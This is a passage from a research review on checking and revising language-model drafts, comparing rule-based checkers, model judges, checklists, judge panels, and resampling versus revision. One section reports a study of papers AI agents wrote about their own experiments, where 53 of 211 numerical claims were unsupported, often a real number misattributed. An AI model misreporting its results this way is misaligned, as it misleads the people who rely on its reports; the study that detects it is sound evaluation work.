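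The claim in the title has not held up well. In tests published in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83.7 percent of 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems without outside help, while GPT-4 had solved 4 percent. But the argument for hard critics applies even to models that plan well, as long as they still make mistakes that a program can detect.

### Logic programs with solver feedback

Those tests come from *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026). Ishay and Lee had models translate problems into answer set programming, a language for stating facts, rules and exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". A solver then finds the combinations of facts that satisfy the program. The model reads the solver's output and either rewrites the program or accepts the answer. The tests covered five models and 1,000 problems, including logic grids, unusual Sudoku puzzles, planning and reasoning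 with exceptions.

The models averaged 51.3 percent without the solver, 54.6 percent with a single attempt at a program and 78.0 percent when they could revise it. Revision raised OpenAI's o4-mini by 45.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had started much higher, by 10.2. But on problems about whether a conclusion holds in at least one possible world, DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0 to 55.3 percent with revision.

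The remaining errors show where the improvement came from. For the four stronger models on the grid and Sudoku puzzles, Ishay and Lee sorted the faults in the final programs:

| Fault | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Program runs too long | 17 | 9 |
| Program gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| Program's conditions contradict each other | 116 | 104 |

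Total errors fell by 352, and errors that stopped the program from compiling fell by 342, so almost all of the net gain on these puzzles matches the fall in the one fault that the solver identifies exactly. Some programs that now compile must have been wrong in other ways, so the models probably fixed a few errors of meaning too. But a clean run shows the model only that the solver could process the program, and a program can leave out one of the puzzle's conditions and still run without errors.

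The model also makes the final decision in this loop, so it is a mixed case. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, 5.1 percent were wrong, compared with 37.3 percent for DeepSeek V3. These are shares of the accepted answers, not the false acceptance rate f, but they still matter to a user. Gemini passed 989 of the 1,000 answers, and 50 of those were wrong. Only 11 problems ended without a pass, so most of the loop's failures were wrong answers passed as correct.

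### Conditions for success and fair comparisons

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a conclusion close to the case for fixed rules. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticize itself works for tasks in general. Correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when developers had trained the model on a large set of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples.

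Kamoi and colleagues also allow an exception for answers that break into parts that are each easy to check. For example, a model can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time. Much of the Korvin biography can be broken up this way too. They think the main difficulty is producing good feedback and that models can generally use it once they have it, though later tests with exact error reports complicate that second claim.

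Their demand for fair comparisons is at least as useful. A study of whether correction improves a draft should start from the best draft the system could have written with the same information. If the loop can search the web, the writer should be able to search before the first draft. CRITIC includes such a test. When ChatGPT had already used search for its first answer, revision raised the score on ambiguous questions from 64.8 to 72.2, but the score on multi-step questions barely changed, from 50.2 to 50.0. When the first answer was written without search, revision raised the multi-step score by ten points. Most of that gain seems to have come from access to search. The comparison is simpler for code, because nobody can run a program before the model has written it.

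Kamoi and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, want claims that a loop beats other methods to rest on comparisons where each method uses the same amount of computation. Ishay and Lee's reported gain does not meet that standard, because they compare several attempts with one.

### What a passed check leaves open

Passing a fixed-rule check shows only that the text satisfies the rule. The results in *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang who led the 2023 study) appear much more damaging to the case for such checks. Two models with about 70 billion parameters answered 300 problems in areas such as competition mathematics, finance, software repair and household planning. Huang tried nine checking methods, including self-critique, running code, a second model and a linter (a program that looks for violations of fixed rules). The reported rate of wrong acceptance was between 76 and 98 percent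 for every method, and for the linter it was 87 percent with one model and 84 percent with the other.

These figures are poor evidence against fixed rules. The linter checked only the format of the output, so it could not detect a wrong answer in the right format. Any score below 1.0 counted as wrong, even on tasks that give partial credit. The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. The summary describes them as the share of wrong answers that a checker accepted, but the appendix defines them as a share of problems. Average scores were around 20 percent, so at least three quarters of the answers counted as wrong. If the figures are shares of all problems or of accepted answers, a checker that accepted every answer would produce figures in much the same range.

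The strangest result is the 87 percent rate for a checker that could see the correct answer and also used the linter. A checker that properly compared each answer with the correct one could not accept most of the wrong ones, so either this checker did not make that comparison or the figure measures something other than the share of wrong answers it accepted.

The rest of Huang's paper supports checking with programs. Huang built a system that sends each problem to a suitable tool and retries when certain programs reject the output. Across six models, average scores on five of the six problem sets rose from 25.5–35.2 percent to 41.3–56.4 percent. In household planning, a 212-line program that tests whether each action is possible raised scores from below 5 percent to 34–49 percent.

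For the software repairs, a program that required a correctly formatted patch raised the score for structure from zero to between 82 and 87 percent, but nobody ran the patches to see whether they fixed the bugs. Huang rightly leaves that score out of the average. Repeatability can also hide errors, because comparing runs won't catch a mistake that appears in all of them. In an earlier version that relied on running code, 30.6 percent of Llama's wrong answers were identical in all three runs, compared with 21.4 percent when the model worked alone.

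### A proposed ranking

Macedo arranges checks for coding agents in five levels, with the most rigorous first:

1. A deterministic test, such as a comparison with a known correct output.
2. A rule applied to the text, such as a schema or a linter.
3. A delayed result from the real world, such as a customer's response.
4. A language model's judgment.
5. A person's approval.

This is a proposal, not a finding. Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by hand but ran no experiment on whether loops with higher-ranked checks produce better work. Half of the loops relied mainly on the first level of check and a fifth on the second, while 22 percent relied on a model's judgment. These figures describe what contributors to one catalogue chose, mostly for software, where tests are often easy to write.

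The ranking is best used to judge how far a loop can run without supervision, and it is a poor guide to how many errors a check will catch. The claim about the tannery passed all four Korvin rules, which belong to the top two levels, but a careful person at the bottom level might have asked for evidence. Macedo accepts part of this limit and treats goals of pure judgment, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize, as unsuitable for loops because no repeatable check could end the loop. Applied strictly, that standard would also exclude much of what people want from a biography, such as that it be clear, fair to its subject and worth reading.

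## The case for using a model as judge

People who favor model judges argue that nobody can write rules for what readers want to know about a text, such as whether the sources support its claims or whether its argument is coherent. For example, a biography can report Korvin's finding about oxygen in hundreds of wordings. A program that looks for words shared with the table would reject many faithful versions, and it would accept a sentence that copied the table's wording but added a "not". Relevance and tone are even harder to check with rules, because they depend on the reader and on the rest of the text.

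Software companies face this problem when they test their own products. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) of Salesforce write that ordinary test programs are no longer enough for a feature that writes summaries. Testing whether a summary is coherent usually requires a language model too.

Rigid rules also reject good text, even in mathematics, where they should do best. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that many were right. The checker had rejected most of these because they differed from the answer key in language, format or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5 percent of the 226,000 rejected answers in that audit were right. They also report that such checkers accept an average of 86 to 93 percent of right answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. If rules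 reject that many right short answers, they would probably reject far more good paragraphs.

### Error rates on short answers

Model judges make plenty of mistakes of their own. Besides the two checkers already compared on 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi give error rates for other models, in percent:

| Checker and material | Bad answers accepted (f) | Good answers rejected (g) |
|---|---|---|
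| Rules, 500 mathematics problems | 0 | 10.4 |
| Model judge, the same problems | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (a scoring model), answers with planted errors | 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Weak model judge, medical criteria | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak model judge, science criteria | 19.8 | 4.4 |

On the mathematics problems, the model judge rejected more right answers and passed more wrong ones than the rules did. If 70 of 100 answers were right, then at these rates the rules would pass about 63 right answers and no wrong ones, while the judge would pass about 59 right answers and 10 wrong ones. But these are short answers with a known solution, which is the best possible case for a rule. The comparison is little evidence of how well a model can judge whether a paragraph follows from its sources, since no rule could check that.

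The rows on medical and science criteria are closer to judging prose, because the judge decides whether a longer answer meets a written requirement. A panel of stronger models supplied the verdicts treated as correct, so any mistake the panel shared with the judge would count as a correct verdict. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of judge. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 percent in balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of good and bad cases judged correctly), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

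Most judges lean toward accepting, but the scoring model in the table leans heavily toward rejecting. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs toward accepting or rejecting depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Tests for computer code are programs, and they often accept faulty code because they cover too few cases.

### Rubrics and checklists

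A request to rate a biography from 1 to 10 leaves the meaning of a 7 up to the judge. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, leaves less to the judge, and a checklist leaves even less because it breaks the criteria into yes-or-no questions. According to *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit for building checklists, the format avoids both the subjectivity of numerical scores and the bias that presentation order causes when a judge compares two texts side by side. For the Korvin biography, one item could be "Does the table support every statement about a cause?"

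Checklists make judges agree more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, has a checklist for each question, fixed before grading starts. An item might require the answer to acknowledge a particular gap in knowledge. The rank correlation between judges was 0.35 with free-form scores and 0.82 with the checklists. That comparison involved only models, though, and judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

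Nguyen and Ghose compared their judges with people, using a collection of summaries that human raters had scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a checklist about each summary. A small statistical model, fitted to the human scores, learned which questions mattered and turned each set of answers into a score. Agreement between judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 means identical scores, and the predicted scores came closer to the human ones on all four qualities.

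Much of this result depended on the fitted weights. Counting the yes answers without weighting them predicted human scores for coherence less well than an ordinary prompt with no checklist. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve a judge's evaluations. A designer who wants a checklist to match human judgment should therefore expect to collect some human judgments first. Even then, the checklist may contain the wrong criteria, which a better judge would only apply more faithfully.

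### Evidence and the judge's own answer

A judge also needs the source in its prompt, because without the table the claim about the tannery sounds plausible. The order in which the judge sees the material may matter as much. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) studied a procedure in which the judge works out its own answer before it sees the draft, then passes the draft only if the two match. Gozel cites an earlier experiment in which the false acceptance rate was 71.9 percent when the judge reasoned with the candidate answer in view, and 1.2 percent when it had to answer first. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also looked at the default judge prompts in eight widely used testing tools. The procedure could apply to 24 of those prompts, and none of them used it.

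Having the judge solve the task before scoring works only if the judge can do the task. Gozel had a model write short Python programs, kept the ones that scored best, and counted those that scored well but failed hidden tests. On a task where the judge's own solution was right, answering first cut the count in two runs from 90 and 93 of 96 programs to zero. On a task where the judge's solution was wrong, the count rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. A few trial questions would have revealed this risk. The larger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the first task in only one of three separate attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time.

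Having the judge write its own answer first doesn't work directly for a whole biography, because there is no single right text, but it could work for individual facts. Before seeing the draft, the judge could try to answer "Why did the tannery close?" from the table. It should find no answer there, which would make the draft's confident explanation easier to catch.

### Separate judges and repeated votes

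A model that misread its source when writing a draft may misread it again when judging the draft. The usual remedy is to have another model judge it, or to have several models vote. If each judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of nine judges should be more reliable than any one of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges decided for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

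n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every judge counts in full, and if r is 1, the whole panel counts as one. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation even an endless supply of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. On two similar sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but finding the best judge requires examples with known answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

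Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of all. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Although the test uses single sentences rather than essays, it is quite close to what a judge of prose does, because checking a claim against a source means asking whether one statement supports another.

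Asking the same judge several times mainly shows how stable its verdicts are, but it can also help a loop avoid spoiling good drafts. When Samanta and colleagues required nine "wrong" verdicts before a revision, the loop spoiled fewer good drafts but also fixed fewer bad ones.

### A program and a model on the same claims

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful direct comparison. The researchers studied papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. The agents' files were public, so the researchers could trace the numbers in the papers back to the results. Of the 211 numerical claims they labeled, 53 lacked support. In 47 of those 53, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. For example, a paper might report a standard deviation as a mean, or give the proposed method a score that the baseline had achieved.

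A search for the number alone would miss nearly all of these errors, just as the rule on years would accept "Born in Velm in 1934". So the researchers wrote a stricter program. It finds every matching number in the result files and counts the words that the number's label shares with the passage around the claim. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers and certifies the claim only if the original number scores higher than all of them. For example, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the matching entry had the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and none of the altered numbers scored as well.

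The model judge was Claude Opus 5.5. It received the instructions the human labelers had used, the passage, and the three best-matching entries that the program had found. These are the results for the 129 claims that had played no part in tuning, of which 94 were traceable:

| Checker | Claims passed | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number occurs anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
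| Strict program | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Model judge | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Program and model both pass it | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Precision is the share of passed claims that were traceable, and recall is the share of traceable claims that passed (1 − g). The program and the model have the same precision, but the model has a higher f. It accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims (36 percent), while the program accepted 7 (13 percent). The model matched the program's precision only because it also passed many more traceable claims.

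Requiring both the program and the model to agree worked very well here. The model confirmed all 51 good claims that the program had passed, so the second check did not reduce recall, and it rejected five of the six bad ones. The sample is small, though, and a larger one would surely contain some good claims that the model rejects.

The right checker for a loop depends on what happens to claims that fail. The strict program failed 43 of the 94 traceable claims, so sending every failure back for revision would mean asking the writer to change many correct numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. When the model approved a claim that the program had not certified, it was right 80 percent of the time.

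They also regraded 30 whole papers with a second model judge. It passed 12 on research integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Each judge gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeated votes from either one would not have revealed the disagreement. This study comes closer to ordinary prose than the other direct comparisons, but it covers only numbers, not tone or argument.

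### Rules first, judge second

A mixed design usually runs the program first because it takes little compute. The judge should then review whichever of the program's verdicts, acceptances or rejections, are less trustworthy. In *TinyV*, the rule's acceptances are final, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters reviews only the rejections. For the Korvin biography, the judge should instead read the drafts that passed, because a wrong year is a good reason to fail a draft, but a draft that obeys all four rules can still be false.

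The two orders have very different error rates. The figures here use the rates from the 500 mathematics problems and assume, for simplicity, that the rule and the judge reject good answers independently. If the judge reviews the rule's rejections, only 1.7 percent of good answers are rejected (0.104 × 0.162). But the judge also reviews every bad answer, so f rises from zero to the judge's 33.6 percent. If an answer has to pass both checks, f stays at zero and g rises to about 25 percent. A judge that reviews the rule's rejections therefore has to be strict. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

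### Learning programs from labeled examples

Another way to combine the two is to have a model write the rules. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with model outputs labeled good or bad. A model proposes small sets of Python checks. The system then picks a promising set, shows the model some outputs that the set wrongly accepted or rejected, and asks for a diagnosis and an improved set. It repeats this for 20 steps. The search favors sets that predict the labels well, with a bonus for sets it has rarely tried and a penalty for each additional check. The final set has one to six checks.

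Most of the tests cover competition mathematics, code and calls to software functions rather than prose, though one covers following instructions. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks, the search raised F1 from 38.8 to 80.1 on mathematics and from 30.1 to 85.1 on function calls. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 rose from 29.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 did not rise on code.

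These scores appear to come from the same labeled outputs that guided the search, so a test on another model's outputs is more informative. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's instruction checks scored 79.5, almost as high as on the original outputs, but GPT-5.4's checks for function calls fell to 49.7, no better than before the search. Some of the learned checks had evidently fitted patterns particular to one model's outputs. When GPT-4.1 could run the checks on its own drafts, its accuracy rose by 17 points on following instructions and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other tests.

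The verdicts also depend partly on a model, which extracts the parts the checks need, such as the final answer or the list of steps, before the checks run. This could help with prose, because a model could extract every claim about a cause and a program could then look each one up. But any claim the model missed would go unchecked.

### Room layouts and drawings

Two studies of visual work, neither of which tests prose, show how a checker's verdicts and comments affect a check-and-revise loop. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) checked room layouts and posters against written requests, such as one for a bedroom with matching nightstands. A user labels about ten layouts as good or bad. GPT-5.4 then writes 50 short checking programs, each unreliable on its own, and a statistical method combines their votes, giving more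 weight to the more reliable programs. When a layout fails, the system can return either the verdict alone or the programs' explanations, starting with those from the most reliable programs.

For five room tasks, a person judged 25 layouts from each method. The loops could run for up to ten rounds:

| Checker in the loop | Layouts the person accepted | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | n/a |
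| GPT-5.4 as judge, looking at an image | 40.8% | 2.9 |
| Combined programs, bare pass or fail | 65.6% | 6.4 |
| Combined programs, detailed feedback | 89.6% | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 was much better at writing programs to check outputs than at judging the outputs itself. The programs could measure exact positions and distances, which a model judges poorly from a picture. They also drew on the user's labeled examples, which may explain part of the gap. On one task, using the model as judge was slightly worse than using no checker, because it accepted many layouts that the user rejected.

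Detailed feedback raised the pass rate by 24 points over bare verdicts from the same programs and took about a third as many rounds. On one of the five tasks, however, the pass rate was 100 percent with bare verdicts and 84 percent with detailed feedback.

Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, looked more closely at judges that accept too easily. They gave two models 100 requests to change a drawing written in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. A typical request might be to remove the teeth from a shark. A judge scored each attempt, and the loop ended when the judge gave a perfect score or after five attempts. Eight people rated the results.

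The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.71. It accepted nearly every good drawing, but 29 percent of the drawings it accepted had a fault. Its F1 of 0.815 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was not far above the 0.751 that another tool in the study reached at a setting that accepted every drawing. Wrong acceptances are especially harmful in a loop because they stop revision while attempts remain.

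Breaking the request into separate properties and judging each one lowered the best F1. It fell from 0.815 to 0.775 when Gemini judged its own drawings, and from 0.778 to 0.578 when Gemini judged those of Qwen3-VL, a weaker open model. Gemini had written its own list of properties and averaged the scores, so this is further evidence against checklists without fitted weights.

The weaker writer gained most from comments, while the stronger one gained more from accurate decisions about when to stop. Reux and colleagues also read 138 exchanges between judge and writer. The comments that led to a perfect drawing located the fault precisely, explained what to change and covered everything that was wrong. They also focused on the original request, whereas some of the less useful comments criticized other flaws in the drawing without addressing what the user had asked for.

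## The case for drawing new drafts instead of revising

Even a precise comment is worth generating only if revising the draft works better than writing a new one. Revising also gives the model an extra attempt, and some of the improvement would have come from that attempt alone. People who favor resampling therefore compare every revision with a new draft written using the same amount of compute.

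Suppose that a fraction p of a model's drafts are good, that the drafts are independent and that the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one of k drafts is good is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one draft in five is good, ten drafts will include at least one good one about 89 percent of the time. This is why drawing 15 fresh answers and checking them with a sound program worked so well in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues.

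A system can also write new drafts in parallel, and the prompt stays short because it doesn't include earlier drafts or feedback on them. The revised Korvin biography inherited its mistaken claim about the tannery from an earlier draft, which can't happen when the system starts over.

### How far to trust an accepted draft

Most checkers do make mistakes, so it matters what share of the accepted drafts is good. Of all drafts, a fraction p(1 − g) are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are bad and pass. The share of accepted drafts that are good is therefore

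p(1 − g) / (p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f)

If half of 100 drafts are good, a checker with f = 0.2 and g = 0.1 passes 45 good drafts and 10 bad ones, so about 82 percent of the accepted drafts are good. If only 20 of the 100 are good, it passes 18 good drafts and 16 bad ones, and the share drops to about 53 percent. The same checker can therefore yield a lower share of good drafts because the writer is weaker or the task is harder.

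Drawing more drafts doesn't improve this share, because each new draft faces the same odds as the last. With p = 0.2, a loop that stops at the first accepted draft ends like this:

| Drafts allowed | Good draft accepted | Bad draft accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| 5 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% | 2% |

The pass rate, the share of runs in which the loop returns a text, rises from 34 percent after one draft to 98 percent after ten. But only 53 percent of the returned texts are good in either case, so the pass rate alone would give a misleading picture of the improvement.

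A designer can also use the formula to decide which kind of mistake to reduce. Cutting f from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the share from 53 to 82 percent, while cutting g from 0.1 to zero would raise it only to 56 percent. Wrong acceptances matter more because they end the search, while a wrong rejection only requires drawing another draft.

In practice, the share of accepted drafts that are bad rises with each draw, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.2). Of the drafts accepted on the first draw, 29 percent are bad. By the fifth draw, the loop has finished nearly all of the easy tasks, so most of the tasks still open are hard. Of the drafts accepted on that draw, 40 percent are bad, even though the writer and the checker have not changed.

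All of this assumes that f is the same for every bad draft, which makes resampling look better than it is. The four Korvin rules, for example, never catch the tannery claim. If a third of the writer's drafts contain it, about a third of the accepted drafts will too, no matter how many drafts the loop discards for a wrong year.

### Weak tests and a ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the few tests that came with each exercise as a weak checker, and judged whether programs were correct with a larger set of tests that other researchers had added later. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set counted as a wrong acceptance. For example, one exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's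 program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The researchers collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Models that were right less often on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without this explanation, since a lower p reduces the accepted share even when f stays the same.

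Even with unlimited attempts, resampling can therefore raise a model's accuracy only to the share of its accepted programs that are right. If a stronger model does better than that on a single attempt, the weaker one cannot match it by resampling. Several models in the study could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90 percent of the passing programs were right.

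Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a loop should make when accepting a wrong program does harm. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and finding nothing scored zero. They did not count the computation used. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all.

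Their explanation is the sorting of easy from hard tasks, and they give figures for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It found 58 percent of the HumanEval exercises easy and got those right 87 percent of the time. It got the rest right 13 percent of the time. The tests passed every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single rejection then raises the chance that the exercise is a hard one from 42 to 83 percent, and the odds for each further attempt follow:

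| Attempt | A right program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second, after one rejection | 26% | 19% |
| Third, after two rejections | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a right acceptance earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the first attempt is worth 0.56 − 4 × 0.11, or about 0.12 points, and the second loses points on average. In general, when a wrong acceptance loses C times as many points as a right one earns, another attempt raises the expected score only if more than C / (C + 1) of the drafts accepted on that attempt would be good. For C = 4 that is 80 percent, which the checker in the earlier example just reaches when half of the drafts are good.

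Wrong acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. For those models, many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that programs that wrongly passed ignored instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did.

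These models are old, and their scores don't show how well current models perform. The argument still holds, because it depends only on p, f and g. A better writer raises p, but people also give better writers harder work, which lowers p again.

A similar problem occurs in mathematics. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and mark those with faulty reasoning. A checker that compares only final answers accepts all of these. The researchers drew up to 256 solutions per problem and used a scoring model to choose among them. Drawing more solutions raised accuracy whether they counted all correct answers or only those with sound reasoning, but the gap between the two measures did not close. For the one model they tested on three sets of problems, the share of correct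 answers with faulty reasoning was higher on harder problems. However, they counted a skipped step as a fault, so some of those solutions may have been terse rather than wrong.

### Whether seeing the failed draft helps

The accepted share limits revision too, because a revised draft has to pass the same checker. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the writer does better when it can see its failed draft.

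Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of repairs and new drafts on equal budgets in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain and repair their own failed programs, and counted each repair as one more program. On a set of harder programming problems, GPT-4's pass rate with ten first drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the rate with 22 fresh drafts. More first drafts make it more likely that at least one is close enough to correct for a repair to work.

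The quality of the comments mattered more than the number of repairs. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to comment on 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3 percent of the time with its own comments and 52.6 percent with the programmers'. Of 80 comments from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were plainly inaccurate. When a weaker model received comments from a stronger one, it beat both self-repair and fresh drafts at every budget, but those budgets counted programs and left out the stronger model's comments.

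A failed draft can also do active harm. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checker accepts no wrong proofs, so wrong acceptances can't distort the comparison. They took hard problems that a model had already failed and varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and an instruction to write a correct proof. The models had four tries with each prompt:

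| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh draft) | 45 | 34 |
| A notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The notice, the failed proof and its error report | 40 | 12 |
| The notice and the error report alone | 41 | 30 |
| The notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

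Models solved fewer than half as many problems when shown their own failed proof as when they wrote a fresh draft. A failed proof of a different theorem did no clear harm, so the presence of a bad proof does not by itself explain the drop. DeepSeek-Prover copied its failed proof word for word in 60.8 percent of its answers when it could see that proof, and in 1.6 percent when it saw the unrelated one instead. For Qwen the figures were 16.6 and 0.6 percent. Li and Li do not claim that the copying caused the failures, but it seems the most likely cause.

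The error report improved Qwen's revisions but not DeepSeek-Prover's. Most of Qwen's improvement came from 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated Lean syntax and the error pointed to it. Even with the report, Qwen's revisions did only about as well as fresh drafts.

Longer loops did not improve the result for revision. On 11 problems per model, with up to 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5 percent of runs when it revised using error reports and 62.8 percent when it wrote a new draft each time. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5 percent of runs with revision and 75.3 percent with new drafts. With so few problems, Qwen's gap could be chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is too large for that. Comparing the methods by number of attempts also favors revision, because its average prompt was 66 to 80 times as long as the prompt for a new draft. When both methods had the same total of text read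 and written, revision fell further behind. When Li and Li counted only the text that the models wrote, Qwen did equally well with both methods.

This evidence is strong, but it covers only two fairly small models on problems chosen for being hard. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons at length before answering may be less likely to copy.

### Answering again or revising

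Tao, Friedland and colleagues reported the closest comparison between self-critique and a redraw in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (July 2026). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and let it keep or change it. As a control, the same model answered the question again without seeing its first answer. They repeated both versions ten times with five models.

On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, revising was about as good as answering again. The scores differed by half a point or less for four of the five models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points lower when it revised. When the models guessed reviewers' ratings from 1 to 10 for 908 film reviews, revising gave all five a squared error 8 to 29 percent higher than answering again. Revising did significantly better on questions about the order of events for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 54.8 percent when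 it revised and 53.0 percent when it answered again, although Tao and colleagues write that revision never produced a significant gain.

Tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ran up to five revision passes on the mathematics questions, using the model's own answers or another model's, and almost all of the change came in the first pass. The only clear gain came when a weaker model revised after seeing a stronger model's answer, and that gain also stopped after one pass. In a smaller check with newer models, a single revision lowered GPT-5.2's score from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

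Part of the loss in accuracy came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another person's and asked the models to agree or disagree. With a prompt to change a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised much less and lost less accuracy.

Tao and colleagues explain the results with information theory. They argue that a model that sees only its own answer has learned nothing new about the question, so revising cannot reduce its uncertainty. This seems too strong, because a model doesn't use all the information in a question in one pass. More work on the same information can help, as it did on the satisfiability puzzles of Stav and colleagues. The explanation fits film ratings better, because a rating leaves little to recheck.

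They also tried telling the models only whether their answer was right. This helped mostly because the models kept at least 97 percent of their right answers. When told that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41.3 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 percent. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would succeed 33.3 percent of the time. GPT-4o did no better, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded only about 17 percent of the time. Being told only that an answer was wrong was evidently not enough to make these models drop an answer they favored or find the right one.

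### Evidence in favor of revising

Drawing new drafts also has a weakness, because the drafts may be much alike. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (August 2026) grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME competition problems by similarity of meaning. On average, two solutions to the same problem fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 solutions fell into only about 2.5. If a model keeps making the same mistake, most new drafts will repeat it.

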